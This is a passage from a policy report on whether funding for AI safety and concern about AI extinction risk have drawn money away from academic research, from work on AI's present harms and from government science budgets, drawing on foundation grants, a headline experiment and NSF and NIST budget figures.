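These sums cover much more than research, including training, policy work and forecasting. Manifund also counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Manifund's figure for Coefficient in 2025 is $58 million higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare, and Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed. Coefficient gave $157 million for technical AI safety research alone in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024.

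The 2026 figure also overstates what researchers will spend this year, because large grants often run for several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be deceptive, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, will receive $68 million over three. Funding did rise sharply from 2025, but some of the increase will pay for work in 2028.

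Even so, investors spend far more on AI than donors spend on safety research. In 2024, venture capitalists put nearly 800 times as much into AI start-ups as Coefficient committed to AI safety, if the wiki's figure is right. The venture capital total excludes what the largest technology companies spend on AI from their own revenue.

### Mainstream AI research

If attention to AI risk diverted money from other research, academic AI researchers are the most likely to have lost it, since they compete for grants on neighboring subjects. The donors' gifts seem to have taken very little money from them. University departments get most of their funding from governments and companies, and none of these gifts came out of a university's budget. Musk's and NSF's grants paid many academics directly. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, concentrates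 on academic research and chose 27 AI safety projects for its $10 million program in 2025.

More recently the biggest grants have gone to independent institutes. Oehlsen named four large grants that Coefficient had recently approved or recommended. Two were for Redwood and Epoch. The others were $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The four total about $308 million, and none was for an existing university department. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes similar growth at another research nonprofit. The donors had not previously funded ordinary AI research, though an academic who saw only these announcements might feel passed over.

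Universities have more reason to worry about losing people than about losing money. Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries, and Tsimerman's institute is meant to get top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If it succeeds, they will spend less time on mathematics, even though no mathematics department loses a grant. But AI companies can pay much more, and they probably hire more of the scientists who leave.

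### The donors' other causes

Diversion is more plausible within a single foundation. Berger explained that Coefficient has traditionally tried to divide its money so that the last dollar given to each cause does equal good, and to shift money when one cause seems to offer more. Under this rule, a donor who becomes more worried about AI should give less to other causes, unless the total budget grows. He acknowledged that "we still face some zero-sum budget decisions".

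But Coefficient's total giving grew by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. If those figures were exactly 50% and $1 billion, giving outside its AI program rose from about $500 million to $650 million while AI giving doubled. Nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026, and Oehlsen wrote that giving to global health and farm animal welfare was also growing significantly.

GiveWell, which recommends health charities that work in poor countries, confirmed that Coefficient had increased its support and set aside $175 million for 2026. In August Coefficient made its largest grant ever to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient has also decided that the charity will by default receive the shares Coefficient acquires by investing in AI and biosecurity companies. The foundation reported that Coefficient expected those investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of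 2027, so malaria prevention may even profit from the AI program.

Global health may still have received less than it otherwise would have. Moskovitz and Tuna have one fortune, and without their concern about AI they might have spent part of the extra $1 billion on malaria, or kept it for later. Berger wrote that their foundation was eager to give faster, partly because it saw more good opportunities, some of them in AI. Other causes most likely lost some money, but much less than a dollar for each dollar spent on AI.

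Most of that loss would not count as diversion here, because mosquito nets are not research. But Coefficient also funds medical research from the same fortune, including late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine. The OpenAI Foundation faces a similar choice. It planned to commit more than $1 billion across its programs within a year. Its priorities include both curing diseases and AI resilience, so any dollar it gives to AI resilience could have gone to medical researchers instead.

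Other donors had less money to divert from established research. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave 86% of its $34 million to AI and 7% to biosecurity in 2025. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and his fund's main purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction, so there is little sign that he took this money from established science.

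### Giving since September 2026

Polls already showed high concern about AI when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* described a surge of public attention.

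The largest increase in funding came before the news of Coxon's resignation. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. On September 9, as the news spread, it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new safety organizations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient's staff must have prepared the project before he resigned.

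New programs appeared over the next few weeks. On September 14, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, and the next day Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, offered $5 million. NVIDIA's gift of computing time followed in October. Commitments this large usually take months to arrange, so Coxon's resignation probably caused few of them, though it may have affected when donors announced them.

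Two joint grant rounds also grew beyond their organizers' expectations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Moskovitz had joined Tallinn as a donor and supplied $29 million, which explains most of the excess. In July, Lightcone Commons expected $15–25 million, and by November it expected about $45 million. Some of its donors may have given more because of September's news, but they also include Tallinn and Moskovitz, who were already increasing their gifts.

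Full-year forecasts don't measure the change any better. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 giving at about $354 million by doubling its growth over six months. The November edition instead used Longview's old target of $200 million. The estimate fell because the method changed, so the drop is not evidence that Longview's donors lost interest after September.

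Some of the new money went to politics. Curi (2026) reported on the spending in October, three weeks before the midterm elections, in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political committees favoring AI safety had become "a major funding force", while their best-known opponent had reported no new donations for the quarter. Public alarm may help candidates sooner than laboratories, and donors who pay for campaign advertisements have less left for research.

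Future giving may depend more on the stock market than on news coverage. Five days before Coefficient announced its expansion, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of donations depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Stan put the amount at stake at $40 billion a year, and even a small part of that would far exceed current grants. Coefficient already has more projects it wants to support than its staff can assess, and Oehlsen called staff time the main limit on its work.

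## Whether AI risk has drawn money from research on AI's present harms

Researchers who study the damage AI already does rely heavily on foundations and federal grants, so they are more vulnerable than computer science departments to changes in what funders favor. In 2023 many of them complained that talk of human extinction was distracting people from their subject, and a few said it was also drawing money away from it.

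### The complaint

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology's dangers, and leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

*Nature* responded in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It said that such talk suited technology companies and got in the way of regulating real harms. It also said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in a reply, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by Alex Hanna of the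 Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender, accused AI companies of using poor research to turn regulators toward imaginary dangers. It also objected that too much AI research came from companies or from academics with industry funding, but it did not say that anyone had lost a grant because of the talk of extinction.

In November, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also made this complaint from inside the industry being criticized. He warned that "somewhat futuristic predictions" could distract from more immediate problems.

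Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". When Strickland asked her about superintelligence in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, she replied that she worried about weapons that decide whom to kill, and about systems that kill slowly by denying people health care or housing.

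The most developed argument appeared in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema. They started from the fact that money and attention are limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also copy one another's worries, so a popular concern can absorb more attention than anyone planned to give it. They compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because the danger is improbable, and making it a global priority would take resources from problems such as climate change. They concluded that making extinction by AI a global priority likewise "necessarily implies" taking attention and resources from work on privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers.

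"Necessarily" is too strong, because making extinction a priority means giving something else less priority, but that need not be work on AI's other harms. Donors could give less to museums, or give more in total. The argument is stronger for a legislature, where a committee that spends a month on one AI bill has a month less for another, and for a single agency with a fixed budget for AI and society. It is weak when the two causes have different donors. Richards and colleagues also claimed less than their critics sometimes assumed. They wanted some research on extinction to continue, and expected parts of it, such as detecting manipulation by AI systems, to help with present problems.

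Defenders of the extinction warnings replied that the two concerns could coexist, as *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued in TIME that August. Some also suggested that a person alarmed by one danger of AI might start looking for others. Both sides made claims about how people behave, and at first hardly anyone checked them.

### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They recruited 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice, for three online experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

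Each participant in the three main groups saw five headlines with their opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about AI's present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results would look significant by chance, so the researchers adjusted their P values. A result is usually considered significant if its P value is below 0.05. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

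| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
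| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Worry about present harms rose in six of the seven results, though only one increase was clearly more than chance. This slightly supports the idea that worrying about one danger makes people worry more about others.

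The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which only just missed the threshold. If the fall were real, reading about extinction would have made people see bias or misinformation as less serious by comparison, as the critics feared. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, and a fall of 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with June's result, which has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way. But half of May's participants were British and all of June's were American, so the two experiments may not have measured quite the same thing.

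Regardless of what they had read, participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports Hoes's conclusion that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

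The experiments provide little evidence about funding. People who rate two dangers separately can raise both ratings, but a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two projects. The first two experiments also asked people to rank the dangers, and the first asked them to support or sign a petition. These tasks are a little closer to a funder's choice, but the paper's main results come from the separate ratings. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with months of news. By February 2024 the control group had lived through the same year of extinction stories as everyone else. If that coverage had already reduced people's concern about bias, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

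Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, praised the paper and admitted that he had been wrong about distraction, having changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the evidence did not support the worry about distraction, either for individual opinions or for the coalitions that lobby for policy. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

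### Policies, searches and followers

Around the end of 2023, a researcher in AI governance examined whether concern about extinction was distracting from AI's present harms, using five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, social media followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. The researcher disclosed leaning toward the side that worries about extinction, and called each kind of evidence weak on its own.

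Government policies are mostly evidence against the complaint. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of alarm about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The best counterexample is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That was a reasonable way to plan a summit, but it would not have reassured researchers who wanted to take part.

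Searches are harder to interpret, because the release of a new chatbot may lead people to search Google for both extinction and bias. The researcher tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of general interest in AI with a simple causal model, using data from January 2022 on. In the model, searches for a topic such as "algorithmic bias" depend on interest in extinction, general interest in AI and unknown factors. Interest in extinction depends on general interest in AI and other unknown factors. If the two sets of unknown factors are unrelated, any link between interest in extinction and searches for the topic that remains after allowing for general interest in AI is the effect of interest in extinction.

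The model covered 14 topics, people and organizations associated with present harms. For ten of them, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction lowered searches for "copyright" by 0.3 standard deviations and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. It raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 and for Bender by 0.4. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from an average week to one with more searches than about 62% of weeks.

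The copyright result is the only sizable sign of distraction, and it is weak evidence because most people who search for "copyright" are not thinking about AI. The favorable results are not much stronger. A newspaper interview in which Bender attacked the extinction warnings would have raised searches for both Bender and the warnings, which violates the model's assumption that the unknown factors are unrelated. The researcher acknowledged that the model was inaccurate.

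Critics of the extinction warnings also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw sudden jumps. All three were arguing publicly about AI at the time, and public arguments can draw attention to both sides. A scholar who measures bias in hospital software and stays out of such arguments might have gained no followers.

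The parallel with environmentalism was the weakest of the five. Some people argue that AI's critics should not worry about distraction, because nobody accuses climate change of distracting from lost habitats or polluted air. The researcher doubted this, because few environmentalists care only about present damage, and those who do sometimes complain that climate change gets all the attention. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and its victims might have been better off if campaigners had concentrated on it. Whether one cause harms another has to be judged case by case.

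### Grants after the alarm

Of the five kinds of evidence, only the grants concern money directly. The researcher listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of work on present harms, to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People.

| Funder and recipient | Up to 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $210,000 (2019); $200,000 (2020); $570,000 over five years (2021) | $1.33 million over three years |
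| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years (2021) | $1.1 million over two years |
| Ford to AI for the People | $300,000 (2021) | None listed |
| MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League | None listed | $500,000 over two years |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1 million over two years (2021) | None listed |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years (2021) | $350,000 over two years |

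Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, a few months after attention to the risk of extinction from AI surged that spring. Its grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was the largest on the list and came two months before Buolamwini said that resources were shifting. Her own organization was not an example of the loss she described, though she may have meant the field as a whole, or money that other people had failed to get.

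The list does not show a boom either. Total awards rose from $3.07 million in 2021 to $3.28 million in 2023, which is less than inflation. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so Ford's staff may have largely decided on the August awards before the alarm, and MacArthur may have made its 2023 grants before it. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in these two foundations' support, but they are too early to show a gradual decline.

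In November 2023 the Ford Foundation also approved $200,000 for a group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to develop policies on both "near- and long-term harms".

### Two foundation coalitions

On November 1, 2023, ten foundations announced a joint effort to make AI serve the public, but members of the group described the funding differently. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) said that they were "collectively contributing more than $200 million", which many readers took as a promise of new money. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* said that they were "already investing" this amount, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said that they "have $200 million invested in this field".

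So at least part of the $200 million, and perhaps all of it, was existing support under a new name. The foundations did not say over what period they would spend the money, so an annual rate cannot be calculated. They planned to meet in 2024 to review progress, but they do not seem to have published an account of how they spent the money. Although the announcement is good evidence that large foundations cared about present harms when extinction was in the news, it does little to show that their giving rose.

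They said they wanted to support five priorities set out by Vice President Kamala Harris, including democratic rights, workers' power and corporate accountability. They hoped to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms", so they did not treat the two as competing.

A second coalition formed in October 2025 with a clearer promise. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced $500 million over five years from ten foundations. Six of them had joined the 2023 effort: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. The other four were Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel. Open Society, Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons and Wallace Global Fund were in the first group but not the second, though they may still fund the subject.

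Humanity AI's money would come to $100 million a year if spread evenly. MacArthur called it new investment, but most of it will pass through each foundation's own programs, and the rest will go into a shared fund. Several of the partners already spent heavily on education, the arts and labor, which are among Humanity AI's subjects. Some of the total may therefore be existing spending under a new label. Mellon, for instance, might count a grant to protect artists that it would have made anyway.

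The first grants give some idea of who benefits. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists $2 million for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, to expand its work on national security, and $500,000 for Data & Society, which studies technology's social effects. Most of the rest went to better-known institutions such as Brookings and the London School of Economics. The shared fund made its first awards in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reported $8 million for 12 organizations, including $500,000 each for AI Now, DAIR and the Partnership on AI, and $3 million for a project led by Data & Society that will hold public discussions in libraries. The other $10 million was for an open competition.

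Humanity AI (2026) took applications for that competition from September 10 to October 21. It wanted projects led by workers, artists, students and other communities, and especially welcomed applicants who had never thought of themselves as shaping AI. A sociologist who studies biased hiring software could join such a project, but campaigners and teachers might be better suited to it. Humanity AI may help the people AI harms a good deal while funding fairly little research on those harms.

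The records also don't rule out losses at particular organizations. DAIR's awards in these announcements fell from $2 million in 2021 to $1.1 million in 2023 and $500,000 in 2026. These figures omit other donors and any renewals outside the two coalitions, and new institutes often get unusually large grants at the start. A proper test would require adding up each organization's annual income from every source and asking any funders who left where their money went instead.

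Foundations cited concerns about ordinary life as their reasons for the second coalition. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, did not want a few companies to make the important decisions about AI. Ford's announcement cited a Pew survey from June 2025 in which half of US adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. Warnings about extinction may have added to that concern and so helped raise money for work on present harms. But chatbots in schools and fears about jobs would probably have produced much of the concern anyway.

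Funding for AI safety has grown much faster, to about $566 million in 2025, several times Humanity AI's annual average. Research on present harms therefore receives a falling share of the money that donors spend on AI's dangers, which may be why some of its researchers feel poorer. But none of the large AI safety funders belongs to either coalition. Money was diverted among these donors only if Ford or MacArthur gave less because others were giving more to AI safety, or if donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn would otherwise have been likely to support work on bias. There is no sign of the first, and the second is doubtful given what else the two men fund.

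The OpenAI Foundation is a possible exception, because work on model safety and research on AI's effects on young people compete for the same "AI resilience" budget. But the foundation had not previously funded the research on young people, so those researchers can hardly have lost money they used to receive from it.

### Federal cuts

The clearest losses came from US government cuts. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) canceled about 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). The canceled grants included work on detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Nearly two dozen funded research on disinformation, election security and related subjects.

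Research on AI's harms made up only part of the total. Many of the grants were meant to bring underrepresented groups into science. The two dozen grants, not all of which concerned AI, were together worth about $18 million if they were of average size.

Lakhani reported in September 2025 that a judge had refused to stop the National Science Foundation (NSF) from ending more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion (*Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation*). A different court had ordered the NSF in June to reinstate some awards, so the final loss is smaller than the total of the announced cancellations.

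NSF said in *Updates on Priorities* (2025) that it was ending grants that no longer matched its priorities, including those on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. Its director had said that the agency would not support research against "misinformation" that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. People familiar with the agency told Nextgov/FCW that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had driven the cancellations. The team's staff had arrived at NSF on April 14, days before the cancellations.

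Nobody involved said that the money was needed for AI safety. The same purge ended grants on environmental justice and on diversity in science education, which had nothing to do with AI, so it would almost certainly have happened even if no one had warned about extinction. In the terms used here, the purge was much closer to taint than to diversion, because politicians had come to distrust a group of subjects that included research on biased or deceptive AI. The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025) described how "woke AI" had replaced discrimination by algorithms as the problem that the White House and the Republican Congress wanted to fix. Congress had subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta and others about their past efforts to make AI fairer.

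The distrust also affected people studying other subjects. Eric Wustrow, an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for research on getting around internet censorship in countries such as China and Iran. In Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, he wondered whether officials had just searched for certain words. NSF denied having a list of words to avoid. Researchers who believe such a list exists have good reason to rename their work, as some climate researchers apparently did, so keyword counts will probably exaggerate the loss.

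Before the cuts, the government was funding both kinds of AI research. NSF and several foundations had given more than $18 million to 44 teams studying the ethical and social effects of new technologies, including AI. This was close to the $20 million that NSF and Open Philanthropy planned to spend on machine learning safety. The two programs might have competed for NSF's money in later years, but the change of administration makes this hard to know. NSF still names AI as a priority, so some of the money from canceled grants may have gone to other AI research, most of which has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

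## Government research budgets, AI safety institutes and the wider push for AI

In November 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency responsible for measurement standards, began setting up an AI Safety Institute. On December 14 six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to complain about how NIST was doing this. They called findings in AI safety research "often self-referential" and wrote that outside groups in the field hid behind secrecy and failed to support their claims. They expected NIST to hold these groups to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

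They also objected to how NIST was choosing whom to fund. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a news report from that month, NIST staff had told the committee on November 2 they planned to give research grants to two outside groups without any apparent competition. Staff then did not mention the plan at a public meeting or a congressional briefing. Two unnamed sources identified one of the groups as RAND, a think tank whose senior staff had contributed heavily to President Biden's executive order on AI. Earlier that year, RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity.

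NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made a decision. It is not clear whether RAND ever received an award. NIST later gave $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a joint center to test AI tools, so at least some of the money it gave outside groups for AI testing went to an established university.

The lawmakers were worried about weak science and favoritism, and did not allege that other research had lost money. Their letter resembles boundary work, except that legislators were doing it instead of scientists. A few months later, NIST's budget would have given them grounds to complain about money too.

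### Money for the US institute

In early 2024, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding* credited Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with securing "up to $10 million" for NIST to set up its AI safety institute. The money had to come out of NIST's existing research funds, though most readers of the announcement would have assumed that Congress was adding it to the agency's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a NIST official's presentation that June, called the money a "reprogramming" of those funds, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million.

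By this report's test, that is diversion, unless Congress would have cut NIST even further without the institute. The loss was small, at most 1.2% of NIST's research budget. Some of the $10 million may have paid for AI work that NIST would have done anyway, which would make the loss even smaller.

NIST's other researchers were already losing money. In written answers to the House Science Committee, NIST (2024) reported that it was reducing grants and similar awards by $12.3 million to help absorb the $33 million cut. A center for forensic statistics led by Iowa State University, which NIST had funded for nine years, lost the $3.8 million planned for its tenth and last year, just as it was preparing to give its methods to working forensic examiners. NIST told Representative Valerie Foushee that the decision was "solely due to budgetary reductions" and did not reflect on the center's work.

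NIST had to find up to $10 million for the AI institute on top of the $33 million cut. It also set aside up to $8.5 million a year to clear a backlog in its database of software flaws, which companies rely on to keep their systems secure. Together these left up to $51.5 million less for everything else, and the AI institute accounted for about a fifth of that. Without the institute, NIST could have paid for the forensic center's last year and had $6 million left over, though it might have spent the money on something else.

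The way NIST chose its cuts made them deeper for fields like forensic science. Congress passed the budget so late in the year that NIST could cut only grants, contracts and travel it had not yet committed to. It also tried to protect subjects that Congress had named as priorities, including "critical and emerging technologies". This left only a few programs to cut. A field can lose money this way without any official deciding that AI matters more.

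For 2025, NIST requested $50 million for AI, including $40.1 million for its AI safety institute. It wanted to turn its trial testing of new models into a dependable system for checking the most advanced ones before release. The same request included $178 million to modernize its radiation physics building, where decay had forced NIST to stop some of the calibrations that protect people who work with radiation. Congress funded neither increase, leaving the research account at $857 million and the buildings account at $88 million, so neither project gained at the other's expense.

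### Two new names and the same budget

The Trump administration has renamed the institute twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce kept it within NIST and also gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems.

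The table compares the center's money with NIST's budget for its own research. The later figures come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. The research column leaves out earmarks, which are money that NIST passes on to projects chosen by members of Congress.

| Budget year | Institute or center | NIST's own research | Share |
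|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | $857 million | 1.2% |
| 2026 | About $11 million | $844 million | 1.3% |
| 2027 (requested) | $27 million | $729 million | 3.7% |

These sums are a tiny share of federal research spending. The government put $57 billion into basic and applied research in 2006 and spends much more today. Even of the 2006 total, $10 million is less than 0.02%, and the $27 million requested for 2027 would be less than 0.05%. A particular forensic laboratory could have lost its grant because of the center, but the center's budget is too small to have caused a loss that scientists in general would notice.

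Its budget also shows that public alarm has done little to raise government spending on AI safety. The institute began with up to $10 million after the warnings of 2023. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November 2026, two months after the next surge of attention, that the center still had $10 million a year. It had also gone months without a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

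Officials have shown more interest in controlling the center than in paying for it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and to the national cyber director. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money.

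Congress may establish the center in law and authorize funding for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that the committee had approved a bill to do so. But authorizing money only permits Congress to provide it later. For example, Congress had authorized $18.9 billion for NSF for 2027, but the president asked for $4.0 billion.

### Britain's larger institute

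Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. ABC News put the US center's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million.

The institute costs about 0.3% of the roughly £20 billion that the British government spends on research and development each year. Other research could have lost at most that share, and it lost less if some of the institute's money would otherwise have been spent outside research. This maximum share is still at least 15 times higher than in the United States, so a British physicist has more reason than an American one to ask what the government would have done with the money.

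### The proposed cuts for 2026

General cuts have threatened the US science budget much more than AI safety spending has. In a letter to the White House, the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026) wrote that President Trump's 2026 budget request would have cut total federal research and development by 22%. NASA, NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy would each have lost at least 20%.

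Foushee put the proposed cut to NIST at 43%, while the American Institute of Physics (AIP) put it at 28%. Both figures seem to describe the same request, measured against different years. NIST had $1,460 million in 2024 and $1,157 million in 2025, and cutting the first amount by 43% or the second by 28% leaves about $832 million. The $303 million difference between the two years comes from the 2024 budget's earmarks for local projects, which Congress did not repeat in 2025. The 28% figure is therefore a better measure of what NIST's own staff stood to lose, though it was still a severe cut.

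Congress rejected the cuts. NIST's total budget rose by 60% in 2026, to $1,847 million, but $663 million of that was for earmarks. Without earmarks, the budget rose by only 2%, and that increase went to buildings. NIST's own research budget fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million.

NSF's total fell by 3.4%, from $9,060 million to $8,750 million. Its main research budget stayed at $7,177 million, which is a small cut after inflation. The science education budget fell by $234 million, or a fifth, and NSF's running costs also fell. The two agencies' totals show no large shift of money from research to AI or anything else. They can't show what happened to individual fields, because NSF can move money between subjects without changing its total.

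A budget also doesn't show what an agency spends. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) complained in August that NSF was 30–40% behind the previous year in awarding its money. For a chemist waiting for a decision, the delay could have had the same effect as a cut, even though Congress had refused to make one.

### The request for 2027

In April 2026 the president proposed even deeper cuts for the following year. The table uses the House Science Committee's figures, without earmarks.

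| | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF research | $7,177 million | $2,982 million | −58% |
| NSF science education | $938 million | $428 million | −54% |
| NIST's own research | $844 million | $729 million | −14% |
| NIST work on AI | $56 million | $73 million | +30% |
| NIST work on quantum technology | $90 million | $62 million | −31% |
| NIST work on biotechnology | $57 million | $38 million | −33% |

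Under the budget request, NIST's research outside AI would lose about $132 million while its AI funding would rise by $17 million, so most of the lost money would leave the research budget rather than move to AI. The cuts include $47 million from quantum technology and biotechnology, which fits the familiar worry that AI is taking money from established research. But even if the whole AI increase came from those two fields, it would account for just over a third of their loss.

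The request would also end a $175 million program that helps small manufacturers improve their production. This is the largest single cut to NIST's work, but the program mostly provides advice and services, so closing it would have little effect on established research.

NSF would spend $655 million on AI, less than in 2025, and would also spend less on the other fields it lists as priorities, including quantum science, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing. AI would still receive about a sixth of NSF's reduced budget, so it may lose less than fields that are not priorities. A mathematician could fairly complain that officials had protected AI from the worst of the cuts, but AI did not cause the cuts. NIST's $17 million increase is less than half of one percent of the $4.8 billion that NSF would lose.

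NSF estimates that the share of competitive proposals it funds would fall from 18% to 7%. It was already turning away good research in 2021, when its director told Congress that it was funding only half of the proposals that deserved support. When so many good applicants are rejected, some will think that almost any visible new program took their grant.

The reasons officials gave for the cuts also have little to do with AI. AIP reported that Kratsios said the president's aim was to "right-size" the federal budget. The grants NSF canceled in 2025 had no connection with AI safety either.

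### The push for AI

Government enthusiasm for AI has moved far more money than fear of it. On November 24, 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, a program to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in a single AI system. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. A law passed that July had already given the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and $115 million to use AI in its nuclear security work.

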